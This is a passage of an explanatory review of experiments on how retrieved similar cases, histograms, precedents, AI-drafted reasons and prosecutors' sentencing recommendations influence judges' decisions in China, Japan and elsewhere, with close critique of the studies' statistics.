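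The second line of reasoning suggests a contrast effect, in which a case looks milder next to a grave one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions in courts, lists both contrast effects and anchoring among the biases found in judges. Here, anchoring on a long sentence in a listed case pulls the new sentence up, while contrast with the grave facts of that case makes the new defendant look less guilty and pulls the sentence down. In the injury case, the harsh list produced both the highest average and the most non-prison penalties.

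The numbers are small, however. If the lists make no difference, the probability of a split as uneven as none of 27 and six of 32 is about 3% by an exact test, and the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. The interviews are also weak evidence. Most of the German lawyers who threw dice denied that the result was relevant to their sentence, so people's accounts of what influenced them can be wrong. The researchers also interviewed only those who had chosen the milder penalties, so we don't know how the others used the same lists.

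### Graver crimes or heavier sentences

The researchers sorted the judgments only by the sentence imposed. Courts usually give longer sentences for worse crimes, so the harsh robbery list probably described more violence, more victims or larger sums. Participants given that list therefore saw different facts as well as different numbers.

If the listed crimes were as serious as the robbery participants were judging, those with the harsh list learned that courts punish such robberies severely, and it was reasonable for them to follow. They could not have known that the researchers had slanted the sample. If the listed crimes were graver, participants should have noticed the difference and discounted the sentences, and the rise in sentences shows that they discounted too little. Neither explanation requires anchoring in the strict sense. To isolate the effect of the number, the researchers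 could have kept the same six judgments and changed only the sentences in them.

Participants probably had little time to compare cases carefully. They took about 75 minutes on average to complete the experiment, which included 24 retrieved judgments, so they could have spent an average of at most about three minutes reading each one. At that speed, a reader is likely to remember the sentence imposed better than the facts, and a busy judge may read at least as fast.

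The experiment also had no comparison group that sentenced without retrieved cases. It shows that sentences depend on which list people see, but not how a list changes the sentence they would have given unaided. The mixed list cannot replace that group because it could itself have raised or lowered sentences. Without that comparison group, we also cannot tell whether the lists made sentences more uniform, which is the main purpose of the courts' tools.

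Participants with the mixed list were more lenient than the real courts in all four cases. With the harsh list, the average sentence was almost the same as the real one for rape (38.68 months against 39) and closer to it for murder, but above it for robbery. A list that the experimenters had slanted towards severity therefore sometimes brought inexperienced participants closer to the real sentence, though that sentence was not necessarily the right one.

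Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most law students have no practical experience or standard training in sentencing. Other experiments have asked serving Chinese judges to read earlier decisions. A judge who already knows the usual sentence for a robbery might rely less on six examples. But suggested numbers influenced the German judges despite their experience, so this is only a possibility.

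The questionnaire at the end also did not test whether participants noticed the slant. Most were confident in their sentences and said the cases had helped them. The researchers take this confidence as a sign that participants had not noticed any manipulation. The questions covered fairness in general and harsher treatment based on gender, age or region, but not whether a list as a whole was too severe. Participants also gave one set of answers for all four cases, although most had seen more than one type of list.

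### A second experiment at Tsinghua

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of this experiment with judges or with a group that saw no cases. The same research group did run a related study, *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), which kept the judgments constant and changed one detail. It recruited 72 people with training in criminal law. Each sentenced three defendants, one for injury, one for arson and one for embezzling from an employer, after reading six retrieved judgments per case.

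The original judgments did not reveal the defendants' gender, so the researchers could add it. In the most slanted lists, the three shorter sentences went to men and the three longer ones to women, or the reverse. In other lists, the genders were balanced. All participants read the same six sentences and facts. If participants picked up the pattern, they should have punished a man more severely after a list in which men received the longer sentences.

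The lists did not significantly shift sentences in the direction of their bias. In the embezzlement case, sentences for male defendants averaged 128 months after lists that favoured men, 122 after balanced lists and 116 after lists that were harsh on men. This is the reverse of the expected order, but the differences could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues had too little data to support their conclusion that developers of similar-case tools need not worry about gender bias in the results. The comparisons had only 11 to 13 people per group, and the embezzlement sentences had a standard deviation of about 24 months. With groups of 12 and that much variation, a study would detect a true difference of roughly 29 months four times out of five, but would usually miss a difference of one year.

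In the questionnaire, participants rated the gender bias of the lists on a scale from −2 (none) to 2 (strong). The average was −1.34 for balanced lists, −0.68 for slightly slanted ones and −0.65 for strongly slanted ones. Participants therefore saw somewhat more bias in slanted lists than in balanced ones, but about as much in slightly slanted lists as in strongly slanted ones. About as many participants suspected bias by age or region, which the researchers had not introduced, as suspected gender bias. They sensed that the lists were unfair but could not identify how. A judge who feels uneasy about a list may therefore not know what to correct.

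### Less variation at the cost of a shift

A badly chosen list might still improve decisions if people without a list disagree widely. Bavli and Mozer, in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (2019), tested this for damages in American civil trials. Jurors in these trials get little guidance on how much to award for pain and suffering or as punitive damages, and their awards are hard to predict. In a large randomised experiment, Bavli and Mozer gave participants acting as jurors information about awards in earlier cases.

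Seeing earlier awards made participants' own awards vary much less, but could also raise or lower them. Bavli and Mozer measured accuracy by combining both effects and found that the reduction in variation far outweighed the shift in size, even when they deliberately chose earlier cases that did not match the facts. Participants' written explanations suggested the earlier awards may have led them to think more analytically.

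A calculation shows how this can happen. The average squared error of a set of decisions is their variance plus the square of their average error. If judges' sentences are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 months, their average squared error is 20² = 400. If a skewed list reduces the standard deviation to 10 months but makes the average sentence 10 months too long, the average squared error falls to 10² + 10² = 200.

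The list is an improvement by this measure, but defendants now spend an average of 10 months too long in prison. Errors used to offset each other, but now most of them make sentences too long, and the narrower spread of sentences makes the courts look more reliable. Mark Geistfeld, whom Bavli and Mozer quote, raised a similar objection in 1995. He argued that if past awards were arbitrary, basing new awards on them might treat like cases alike only by getting them all wrong.

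The trial's result is good evidence that imperfect comparisons can reduce disagreement. It does not show whether courts should accept imperfect comparisons in criminal cases in exchange for less disagreement. A measure that counts a month too many and a month too few as equal errors does not account for the view that excessive punishment is worse.

### When a chart replaces the list

Some tools summarise past sentences in a graph. Japan has used such graphs for years in trials where lay judges, who are members of the public, decide guilt and punishment alongside professional judges in certain serious cases. Saeki and Watamura (2014) explain in *The Impact of Sentencing Decisions about Similar Cases and Others' Opinion* that lay judges see charts of the distribution of sentences in similar cases.

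Watamura, Wakebe and Saeki (2014), in *Experimental verification of the anchoring effect of a punishment reference histogram*, tested how a histogram of past sentences affects the sentences people choose. The histogram was a bar chart showing how many cases fell into each range of prison terms. Eighty undergraduates listened to a murder trial and chose a prison term. About half saw a histogram with a clear peak at 5 to 10 years, a fairly short term for the crime described, and the rest saw one without that peak. Those who saw the peak chose significantly shorter terms.

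This result alone doesn't show that the picture had any influence beyond the data in it. The two histograms contained different data, and a peak at 5 to 10 years indicates that courts often give sentences in that range. The students may simply have followed that information.

In a second experiment, Watamura and colleagues presented the same sentencing data as a histogram and as a table. The histogram's peak influenced sentences more strongly than the table did. A histogram of the same shape that showed different data did not have this influence, so the shape alone was not enough. The researchers attribute the effect to the visual attraction of the peak.

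If they are right, the software designer's choices about the chart, such as the width of the bars, can influence the sentence. Suppose that 20 sentences are spread evenly between 5 and 10 years. A chart with five-year bars shows them as one tall bar, while a chart with one-year bars shows five short bars of four cases each. Only the first chart draws attention to one bar. The Japanese experiments did not compare bar widths, so this effect is a prediction.

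In *The Impact of Previous Sentencing Trends on Lay Judges' Sentencing Decisions* (2018), the same researchers, Saeki and Watamura, also tested the safeguard that Wu and Lin propose for Chinese judges, which is to form an opinion before seeing the chart. About half of the participants stated a sentence before they saw a fictional chart of past sentences, and the others gave their first opinion afterwards. One comparison between the groups was significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers included people who had admitted to poor concentration or left pages blank. Saeki and Watamura warn that the result is not stable. The experiment therefore offers little support for the safeguard as a way to reduce the chart's influence.

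### A range in place of a single figure

Little Judge Bao's sample table ends with a range of 27 to 28 months, and other tools could show much wider ranges. A range looks more cautious than a single figure, so designers might hope it influences judges less.

*The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments, on quite different subjects, that compared point anchors with interval anchors. A point anchor is a single number, as in "Would you buy a computer for more or less than $1,000?" An interval anchor is a range, as in "Would you buy a computer for $800 to $1,200?" Both kinds had highly significant effects on later answers in all four experiments, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds.

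These results are evidence against the idea that replacing a single figure with a range makes a display harmless. They don't prove that the two formats have exactly the same effect, and a judge may treat a range of sentences differently from a range of prices.

A range may still be better to display than an average, because it can show how much past sentences varied. If a tool displays 12 to 36 months, the judge knows that other courts disagreed and may feel freer to give reasons for a sentence near either end. But the range has to come from past sentences, not from a formula like Little Judge Bao's.

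### The contribution of cases, numbers and graphics

The strongest direct evidence is for the effect of which cases are listed. In the Tsinghua robbery case, changing the mix of six judgments changed the average sentence by up to 17 months. That figure includes the effect of whatever participants learned from the facts, as well as any influence of the numbers, and the researchers had deliberately slanted the lists. A program that searches for similar wording is not designed to favour harsh judgments, but it could still do so in a particular case. The order of its results may also affect judges, though neither Tsinghua experiment varied the order. Wang and colleagues cite research in which the ranking of search results changed the preferences of undecided voters.

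The separate effect of the number is harder to estimate. Experiments with dice and prosecutors' demands show that a number can shift a sentence, but none of the studies of lists kept the cases constant and changed only their sentences. An average or a suggested sentence could have a stronger effect than a list because it spares the judge from weighing several cases, or a weaker one because it comes without a persuasive story. An experiment could test this by giving one group six full judgments and another only their average.

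The Japanese study compared a histogram with a table of the same data and found that the histogram had the stronger influence. This comparison isolates the effect of the graphic form better than the Tsinghua experiment isolates the effect of the number, but it is the only evidence on graphic form, and its results may not carry over to professional judges.

In a real tool, these influences build on one another. The program selects the cases, calculates their average sentence and draws a chart. If it mistakenly selects more serious crimes, both the average and the chart's peak will be too high. A judge who has the list of cases can find the mistake by reading the judgments, but the chart alone doesn't show the facts needed to spot it.

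## Experiments with Chinese judges on earlier decisions and AI-drafted reasons

The Tsinghua experiments tested law students, most of whom had never sentenced anyone. Other researchers have shown earlier decisions to serving Chinese judges, and two of them have studied judges who let a language model write the reasons for their judgments. None of this work used a similar-case tool, but it separates effects that the Tsinghua experiments could not. An earlier case may change how a judge reads a legal rule, who wins, how long the sentence is or what the judge writes, without changing all four.

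Surveys asking Chinese judges whether earlier decisions influence them have produced contradictory answers. *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) cites a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong province, in which 62% said earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions. In a 2007 survey in one city of the same province, more than 90% said they paid attention to earlier judgments. The Supreme People's Court had repeatedly told judges since the 1980s not to cite ordinary earlier judgments as the basis of a decision, so judges who relied on them had a reason not to admit it. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing the decisions of judges who were shown different material.

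### One sentence about a case in Henan

In the summer of 2015, Chen and Li sent a questionnaire to judges at 19 courts in ten regions of China, and 407 judges completed it. The questionnaire described a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months. He often assaulted her, she was afraid to break up with him, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. Intentional killing normally carries at least ten years in prison in China, or three to ten years if the circumstances are relatively minor. A 2015 opinion of the Supreme People's Court adds that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser may receive a lighter sentence. The judges had to decide whether three months of abuse counted as "long-term".

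About half of the judges, chosen at random, also read about a similar recent case in Henan province, in which the couple had lived together for two months and the court had given the woman a lenient sentence. All the judges then said whether the leniency provision applied and what sentence they would impose.

| Does the leniency provision apply? | Told about the Henan case | Not told |
|---|---|---|
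| Yes | 161 | 145 |
| No | 32 | 51 |
| No answer | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 203 | 204 |

Among the judges who answered, 83% of those told about the Henan case said yes, compared with 74% of the others. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 percentage points. If we count the 18 judges who gave no answer as not applying the provision, the difference falls to 8 points and the p-value rises to about 0.055. So the effect is probably real but modest, with about one judge in eleven giving a different answer because of the Henan case.

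The judges had only a few words on the facts and outcome of that case, and nothing on the Henan court's reasons or even on whether it had applied the same provision. A judge could still reason that if another court thought two months was long enough, three months should be too. Chen and Li add that real Chinese judgments often contain little more than the facts and the outcome, so their one-sentence summary may be closer to ordinary practice than it looks.

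### Why the sentences did not change

Judges who thought the provision applied gave shorter sentences than those who did not. But as a group, the judges who had read about the Henan case did not give detectably shorter sentences than the others (p = 0.622).

Chen and Li offer two explanations. The first is that the provision says a judge *may* reduce the sentence, so some judges may have accepted that the woman qualified without feeling enough sympathy to reduce hers. The second is the difference in units. If "two months" worked as an anchor, it could have lowered the judges' idea of how long "long-term" is without affecting a sentence they expressed in years. Frederick and Mochon similarly found that estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds influenced people's later estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but estimating it in tons did not.

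The experiment may also simply have been too small to detect the expected effect on sentences. Suppose that judges who apply the provision give sentences two years shorter than they otherwise would. The Henan case led only about 9% of judges to apply it, so the average sentence would fall by 9% of 24 months, or a little over two months. If the sentences had a standard deviation of three years, an experiment with 407 judges would reliably detect only a difference of at least about ten months. The result therefore rules out a large effect on the average sentence, but not the small one that the change in legal interpretation would produce.

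This experiment is compatible with the claim that past cases shift sentences if they do so mainly when the judge can see how long the earlier sentence was. In the Tsinghua robbery case, where a different list of judgments changed the average sentence by up to 17 months, participants read judgments that contained actual sentences. Chen and Li's judges read only that the Henan sentence was "lenient", with no number of years to move towards. If this explanation is right, a tool that lists the charge, the legal findings and the prison term could influence judges in two ways, through the charge and legal findings and through the length of the prison term, and Chen and Li tested only the first.

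That route could still matter to a defendant. A killing in "relatively minor" circumstances carries three to ten years, and other killings carry ten years or more. An earlier case that persuades a judge to use the lower range can change the sentence by far more than the few months a displayed average might add or remove.

### Which judges responded

The Henan case mainly influenced judges who had passed the bar exam. Those who had not passed did not follow it, and the difference was significant. A judge at one of the courts later told Chen and Li that this was because judges who have not passed the exam firmly believe that cases have no place in interpreting a statute. These judges are a small and mostly older share of the judiciary, and as they retire, the average judge may become easier to influence with a past case. However, Chen and Li tested several characteristics at once, and they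 warn that the exam itself may not be the cause.

They also gave the questionnaire to law students and compared 385 of their responses with the judges'. The Henan case had about the same effect on both groups, and Chen and Li conclude that judges have not learned on the job to give other courts' decisions special weight. The comparison is too imprecise to prove this, because with samples of this size the test could miss a difference of several points between the two effects. But the comparison gives some support to experiments that use students in place of judges, including those at Tsinghua.

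Some judges may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Chen and Li consider this unlikely, since the judges filled in the forms anonymously in their own offices and returned them in sealed envelopes. They also argue that a judge eager to please would have shortened the sentence too. This argument is weaker, because a judge who had no figure to copy may not have known what answer would please the researchers.

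### A war crimes appeal with one precedent

In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province a full appeal file and 50 minutes to decide it, rather than a one-paragraph case that takes a few minutes. They recruited the judges in April 2016 at a training college, where the judges were attending classes on academic writing.

The file came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes committed there in the 1990s. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting for supplying an army he knew was committing atrocities. The one legal question on appeal was whether the general must have directed his help specifically at the crimes, or whether it was enough that the help contributed substantially to them. The researchers chose an international case because the judges would not already know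 the law, and only one judge reported knowing any of it beforehand.

Each judge received the agreed facts, the two sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. The researchers chose that decision at random from three:

- One stated that help need not be specifically directed at the crimes, which was bad for the general. But it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the perpetrators, so a judge could distinguish it.
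- Another defined aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime, which was good for the general. But the court had said so only in passing.
- The last was the tribunal's real decision in the general's own case, which had overturned his conviction. The researchers had changed the names and some background facts, so it looked like a decision about someone else who had done the same things.

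A judge who followed the last decision would have had to acquit.

| Earlier decision | Judges | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, against the general | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Weak, for the general | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Strong, for the general | 10 | 4 (40%) |

The strong precedent reduced the share of judges who upheld the conviction by more than 40 percentage points, and the difference was significant against either weak precedent (p = 0.015 and p = 0.039). The two weak precedents pointed in opposite directions, but the results in those groups were almost the same. This is encouraging for anyone who wants judges to compare cases carefully, because the judges responded to a decision that matched their case in every important respect and showed no clear response to decisions they had good legal grounds not to follow.

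But only ten judges saw the strong precedent. If one of the six who overturned the conviction had upheld it, the p-value for the comparison with the weak precedent against the general would have risen from 0.015 to about 0.07. Seven of the 48 judges also gave reasons that ignored the law or the agreed facts. Two of them were among the six who overturned the conviction after reading the strong precedent. Both seem to have denied that individuals should answer for the acts of a state, although such a tribunal exists to hold them responsible. Without those seven judges, the shares who upheld the conviction were 89%, 80% and 50%, and the overall difference between the precedents was no longer significant (p = 0.10). Liu and colleagues think a chance result is less likely because they had expected an even larger effect. The experiment is good evidence that a closely matching case can change an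 outcome, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

The researchers also varied the general's nationality, biography and attitude, none of which was legally relevant. Judges upheld the conviction of an unsympathetic Serb in 87% of cases and that of a sympathetic Croat in 64%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098), but it is about half as large as the effect of the strong precedent.

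### What the judges read

The computer recorded, in ten-second steps, which passages each judge had open. The judges took an average of 21.5 minutes, less than half the time available. They had the precedent open for 2.9 minutes and the statute for 0.8. Of the 47 judges who opened at least one of the two, 32 opened the precedent first.

Liu and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that the judges cared about precedent. The order is more persuasive, since the judges came from a system that officially puts statutes first. The reading times are weaker evidence, because the precedents were about three times as long as the statute and judges kept them open for about three and a half times as long. The researchers reply that nobody could have read either document in full, so the times still reflect choices. But a judge can read one article of a statute in a moment, and needs much longer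 to find out what a court decided and why.

Three minutes is also very little time to read a decision of up to 34,000 Chinese characters. The briefs discussed the precedent and linked to its key passages, so most judges probably relied on the parties' lawyers to tell them what mattered in it. A judge who uses a similar-case tool alone doesn't have that help. The software may highlight matching facts, but no opposing lawyer will point out that the case is different.

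### Influence without a citation

Only 14 of the 48 judges (29%) mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. Eight said they followed it, and six refused to. The strong precedent also changed outcomes among the 34 judges who did not mention it (p = 0.02 for the difference between the three precedents). This comparison is no longer fully random, because it excludes judges based on what they wrote after reading the precedent, but it shows that the effect did not come only from the judges who cited the case.

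The gap is even clearer in the judges' own texts, which Liu and colleagues print in an appendix. Of the ten judges who had the strong precedent, two mentioned it, one to follow it and one to reject it. So at least five of the six who overturned the conviction left out a decision that had probably been decisive for some of them. Another judge, who had the weak precedent against the general, wrote that specific direction should not be an element of the offence because requiring it would let those behind the scenes escape justice. The judge did not mention that an appeal court had already ruled in that precedent that it was not an element. A reader can't tell whether the judge took the rule from the precedent or worked it out alone.

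Judges have also left Guiding Cases unacknowledged when deciding real cases. Chen and Li cite a survey of 105 judges that a Stanford University project published in 2014. Of the 57 who had considered a Guiding Case while deciding a real one, none told the parties which case it was. Of these, 25 quoted or paraphrased it without naming the source, and 32 did not quote, paraphrase or name it. Since 2015, judges have had to identify the Guiding Cases they rely on, but the rule does not cover the ordinary judgments in a database, which are far more numerous.

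When a judgment doesn't cite a precedent that influenced it, the losing side may not know to challenge that precedent. The prosecutor in the war crimes appeal, for example, might have had a good argument that the precedent was wrong or that its facts were different. If the judgment refers only to the statute, the losing side will attack the judge's reading of the statute, and the appeal court will check whether that reading is defensible. Both the losing side and the court may overlook a mistaken comparison with another case.

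Later courts can also misjudge how much support a decision has. Suppose that one court reads "long-term" to include two months, and five others see its judgment and follow it without saying so. A seventh judge who searches for similar cases finds six judgments that agree and seem independent, although only one court thought the question through. Chen and Li warn of such cascades when courts defer to one another without reflection. If the five courts had cited the first judgment, the seventh judge could trace theirs back to it and examine its reasoning.

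Liu and colleagues do not think this settles whether judges should cite more earlier decisions. French courts rarely cite them, and the French legal system works well. Judges who are not used to reasoning from cases may do it badly in public, and longer reasons would slow down courts that are already overloaded. The researchers find the argument based on poorer parties' interests more persuasive. When cases influence judges without being cited, a party needs a specialist lawyer to find out which ones matter, and not everyone can afford one.

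The judges in this experiment may also have been less likely to cite the precedent than judges would be today. They took part four years before the Supreme People's Court required similar-case searches, and many may have thought that citing a precedent was improper. Some might have assumed that it was proper in an international tribunal. Liu and colleagues argue that if the judges had followed the precedent only because they thought international law demanded it, they would have cited it.

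### American judges and the same appeal

In an earlier experiment, Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges a version of the same appeal. The judges generally discussed the precedent and often claimed to follow it, but it did not influence their decisions. Liu and colleagues call this the exact opposite of their own result in China.

The American and Chinese judges' written reasons differ strikingly, but the contrast in outcomes is probably overstated. The American experiment compared only two precedents, apparently the two weak ones, and those did not measurably change outcomes in China either. We don't know whether American judges would have responded to a decision that matched their case exactly.

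In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the American version of the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions. A test of one older model on one case doesn't show how today's court software treats precedent. But the result suggests that a model may give a cited case more weight than the judge using it would, which matters once the model also writes the judgment.

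### When a language model writes the reasons

Courts in Shenzhen have used a large language model to draft judgments since 2024. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of such a model by any court to generate judicial opinions. They describe a fixed sequence in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the reasons and issues the final judgment.

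In principle, this sequence keeps the judge in charge. It meets the official demand that people, not machines, decide cases. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, repeated this demand in September 2025. The sequence also resembles the safeguard that Wu and Lin recommend, since the judge forms an opinion before consulting the AI. Because the model is given the judge's decision first, it can't anchor the judge on a decision of its own.

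Liu and Li worry instead that the sequence strengthens whatever the judge thought first. The model starts from the judge's conclusion and generates arguments for it. If the judge has decided that a contract is void, the model will produce reasons why it is void, though it could probably have produced equally fluent reasons why it is valid. The resulting well-organised text can feel like a second opinion to the judge, although it contains no independent judgment on who should win.

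A judge who does not write the reasons also loses a chance to notice a mistake. While writing, a judge may find that one step does not follow or that a piece of evidence does not fit, and may change the decision. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu with Chinese judges as evidence that the duty to write a decision matters. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says that a convenient tool may make judges less likely to write and think thoroughly, and that they can easily direct a model to write anything they want.

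Suppose judges' first decisions are wrong in ten cases out of 100. If writing the reasons themselves reveals three of those mistakes, seven wrong judgments remain. If they only revise a model's draft and notice one mistake, nine remain. The model did not suggest any of the wrong outcomes, since it only wrote up what the judges had already decided. A study that looked only for judges who changed their minds to agree with the model would therefore miss the two additional errors.

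The weight of advice can't measure this effect either, because the model's "advice" is the judge's own decision. Researchers would need to compare judges who write their own reasons with judges who revise a draft, and count how often each group corrects a wrong first decision. Confidence would be worth measuring too, since a judge may become surer of a decision without changing it.

In an experiment with real judges, Liu and Li tested their idea that drafts entrench first decisions, and they describe the result as "mixed evidence". This is much weaker than the bulletin's summary of the research, which says that AI may reinforce judicial bias and does not mention that the evidence was mixed. The idea is plausible and has support from other behavioural research, but the experiment neither clearly confirmed nor clearly refuted it.

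A draft could even improve a judge's first decision. The Shenzhen system retrieves earlier cases as well as drafting reasons, so the judge may find a judgment that contradicts the planned outcome. If the system shows the strongest contrary judgment, it provides opposition that a judge writing alone lacks, but retrieving only cases that support the decision makes the problem worse.

Liu and Li expect judges to keep making up their minds first even as the technology improves, because judges are accountable for the outcome and machines are not. That may be too optimistic, since judges can remain accountable and sign the judgment without having decided first. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the Shenzhen system also analyses the facts and key issues of a case and assists during the trial. A judge who reads the software's list of key issues before deciding has already received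 some guidance, even if the software never proposes an outcome.

### How far the Shenzhen system has spread

Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, from filing a case to preparing documents. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which built the system, has announced that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will introduce it. These figures do not show how many judgments contain model-drafted reasons, since many of the 85 procedures do not involve reasons.

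The court credits the system with a large rise in output. According to its figures, each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, which is 249 (50%) more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong provincial average. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, judges in civil and commercial cases resolved 49 cases a month in the first months after the system's introduction, compared with 33 a year earlier.

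Neither comparison shows how much of the increase the software caused. The court may have received more simple cases, or reorganised its work at the same time. The starting caseload is also uncertain, because the academy puts the usual number at nearly 600 cases a year per judge, while the court's figures imply 495 for 2024. Measured against 600, the rise to 744 is only 24%. The academy also reports that the total number of resolved civil and commercial cases rose by 31%, compared with 48.5% per judge. If both figures cover the same cases and periods, about 12% fewer judges were handling those cases.

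The time available per case matters more to the quality of decisions than the number of cases. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, 495 cases allow about four hours for each, including the hearing. At 744 cases, the average falls to about two hours and 40 minutes. This does no harm if the software saves that much time on typing and searching. But if courts come to expect 744 cases from every judge, judges may have little time left to question a draft that already reads well.

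### What changes the outcome and what appears in the reasons

The experiments measured different things, so the table compares them only roughly.

| What the judge saw | Effect on the outcome | Appearance in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Another court's lenient decision, without a figure (Chen and Li) | More judges applied the leniency provision; no detectable effect on the sentence | Not measured |
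| Closely matching precedent (Liu and colleagues) | Far fewer judges upheld the conviction | 2 of 10 judges mentioned it |
| Weak precedents (Liu and colleagues) | No detectable difference between them | 12 of 38 judges mentioned them |
| AI draft of the judge's own decision (Liu and Li) | Mixed evidence that it reinforces the first decision | The model writes the first version |

If anything, judges cited the strong precedent, which changed outcomes, less often than weak ones. The sample is too small to establish that difference, but large enough to conclude that citations are a bad measure of influence. Most references to earlier cases in these 48 judgments were to weak precedents, and judges cited several of those in order to reject them. For the remaining 26 judges with a weak precedent, there is no sign that it affected the decision or the text.

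A judge who writes alone may leave out a case that influenced the decision. AI drafting could introduce the opposite error, because a model that retrieves cases may cite one that the judge never considered. The losing party would then see more citations and might believe it had learned more about why it lost. To find out which cases played a part, an appeal court would need a record of which cases the software displayed and when the judge opened them, like the record that Liu and colleagues' computer kept.

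## Recommended sentences in real cases

Most Chinese judges who sentence a defendant already have a proposed sentence in front of them, whether or not they use a similar-case tool. When a suspect admits guilt and accepts punishment, the law requires the prosecutor to propose a sentence. Court records therefore contain a huge number of proposed sentences alongside the sentences judges imposed. The records show how often the two match, but it is much harder to find out whether the proposal influenced the judge.

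### How the recommendation reaches the judge

Under China's plea leniency system, suspects can receive a lighter sentence if they confess and accept the punishment that the prosecutor proposes. The legislature added the system to the Criminal Procedure Law in 2018, after a pilot that began in 2016. Sun (2024) describes the procedure in *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的“一般应当采纳”条款* and argues that the legislature should repeal the clause under which courts should generally adopt prosecutors' sentencing recommendations. The prosecutor informs suspects of their rights and hears their views, and the suspect signs a statement accepting the proposed sentence. The prosecutor then sends the statement and the sentencing recommendation to the court with the case. The recommendation covers the main penalty, any additional penalty such as a fine, and whether the defendant should get probation.

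Article 201 of the amended law states that the court "generally should adopt" the charge and the recommended sentence. It lists five exceptions:

- the conduct is not a crime, or the defendant should not face criminal liability
- the defendant pleaded guilty against his or her will
- the defendant denies the charged facts
- the court finds a different offence from the one charged
- other circumstances could affect the fairness of the trial

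If the judge finds the recommended sentence "obviously inappropriate", the prosecutor may adjust it. In 2019, the central judicial and law enforcement authorities issued guiding opinions that also require the court to notify the prosecutor. The court sets its own sentence only if the prosecutor refuses to adjust the recommendation or the new one is still obviously inappropriate. Under a strict reading, a judge who would have chosen 10 months can't reject a recommendation of 12 just because it seems a little long.

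Prosecutors and courts disagree about how strictly to read the rule that courts "generally should" adopt the recommended sentence. A leader of the national prosecution service wrote that the law had transferred part of the judge's discretion to prosecutors, and in 2021 the service told local prosecutors that they should generally appeal when a court changes the sentence without notifying them. The Supreme People's Court replied that sentencing still belongs to the courts, and that a judge who has heard both sides on the sentence at trial may depart from the recommendation without notifying the prosecutor first. In *认罪认罚案件量刑建议研究*, Chen Weidong thinks "generally should" can only mean "should", but that the court decides what is obviously inappropriate and has no legal duty to give the prosecutor notice. A judge who departs from the recommendation may win this argument on appeal, but can avoid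 it by adopting the recommended sentence.

Under the 2019 opinions, prosecutors should also generally recommend an exact sentence instead of a range. Chen would limit exact recommendations to simple, minor cases because China's sentencing guidelines are not detailed enough for the rest. Zhou (2020) argues in *量刑的实践及其未来走向* that the punishment an offender deserves is itself a range, so requiring an exact figure may not be feasible.

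Prosecutors have nonetheless largely met that demand. Xu Quanzhi (2024), in *認罪認罰案件檢察機關量刑建議精准化之路徑探要*, cites official figures showing that in the first quarter of 2023, 95% of recommendations were exact and courts adopted 97%. Sun puts these shares at 97.2% and 97.5% for the whole of 2023.

Judges elsewhere adopt far fewer recommendations in some kinds of case. Sun cites a study of an unusual group of defendants, 130 American doctors convicted of illegally selling opioids after plea deals between 2015 and 2019. Judges adopted the prosecutor's recommendation in only 42 of these cases. American judges also often override risk-assessment software, which, according to *Man and machine*, has had at most modest effects on their decisions.

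### Agreement before the trial

Judges influence prosecutors' recommendations, so an adoption rate of 97.5% can overstate prosecutors' influence over judges. In more than five years of fieldwork, Sun found that prosecutors negotiate sentences more with judges than with defendants. The prosecution service assesses its staff strictly on how many of their recommendations courts adopt, so prosecutors ask the trial judge to agree to a figure before they have the suspect sign. If the judge says eight months would be right, the prosecutor recommends eight months and the judge imposes it. This counts as an adopted recommendation in the statistics, although the figure may have been the judge's own.

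Defendants usually have little say in the sentence the prosecutor recommends. Most have no defence lawyer, and the duty lawyers who assist them mainly witness the signature. Chen Ruihua (2025), in *论量刑协商机制的实质化*, describes the result in many cases as agreement without negotiation. In the Mainz experiment, the defence's demand moved sentences at least as much as the prosecution's, but in a Chinese guilty-plea case the defendant has already signed the prosecutor's figure, so the judge often has no competing number.

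Sun describes cases in which the defendant had signed the statement but the lawyer argued at trial for an acquittal or a lower sentence. In others, lawyers believed their client was innocent but asked only for leniency, because they feared the client would lose the reduction if convicted. The courts acquitted anyway. A recommendation that both sides appear to support can therefore be wrong.

### A study of 520 sentences

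Lin and Ma (2018), in *Sentencing recommendations, anchoring effect and fairness in criminal justice*, analysed 520 sentences from a city they call K. They treated the prosecutor's recommendation as the anchor. Using statistical analysis, they found that it had a marked influence on the prison terms, fines and length of probation that the court imposed.

A judge may have a clearer idea of the usual prison term than of the usual fine. If so, the judge would have more reason to rely on the prosecutor's recommendation when setting a fine. But a prosecutor who knows the local court's habits could also predict its fines, so the recommended and imposed amounts could match closely even if the recommendation had no influence on the judge.

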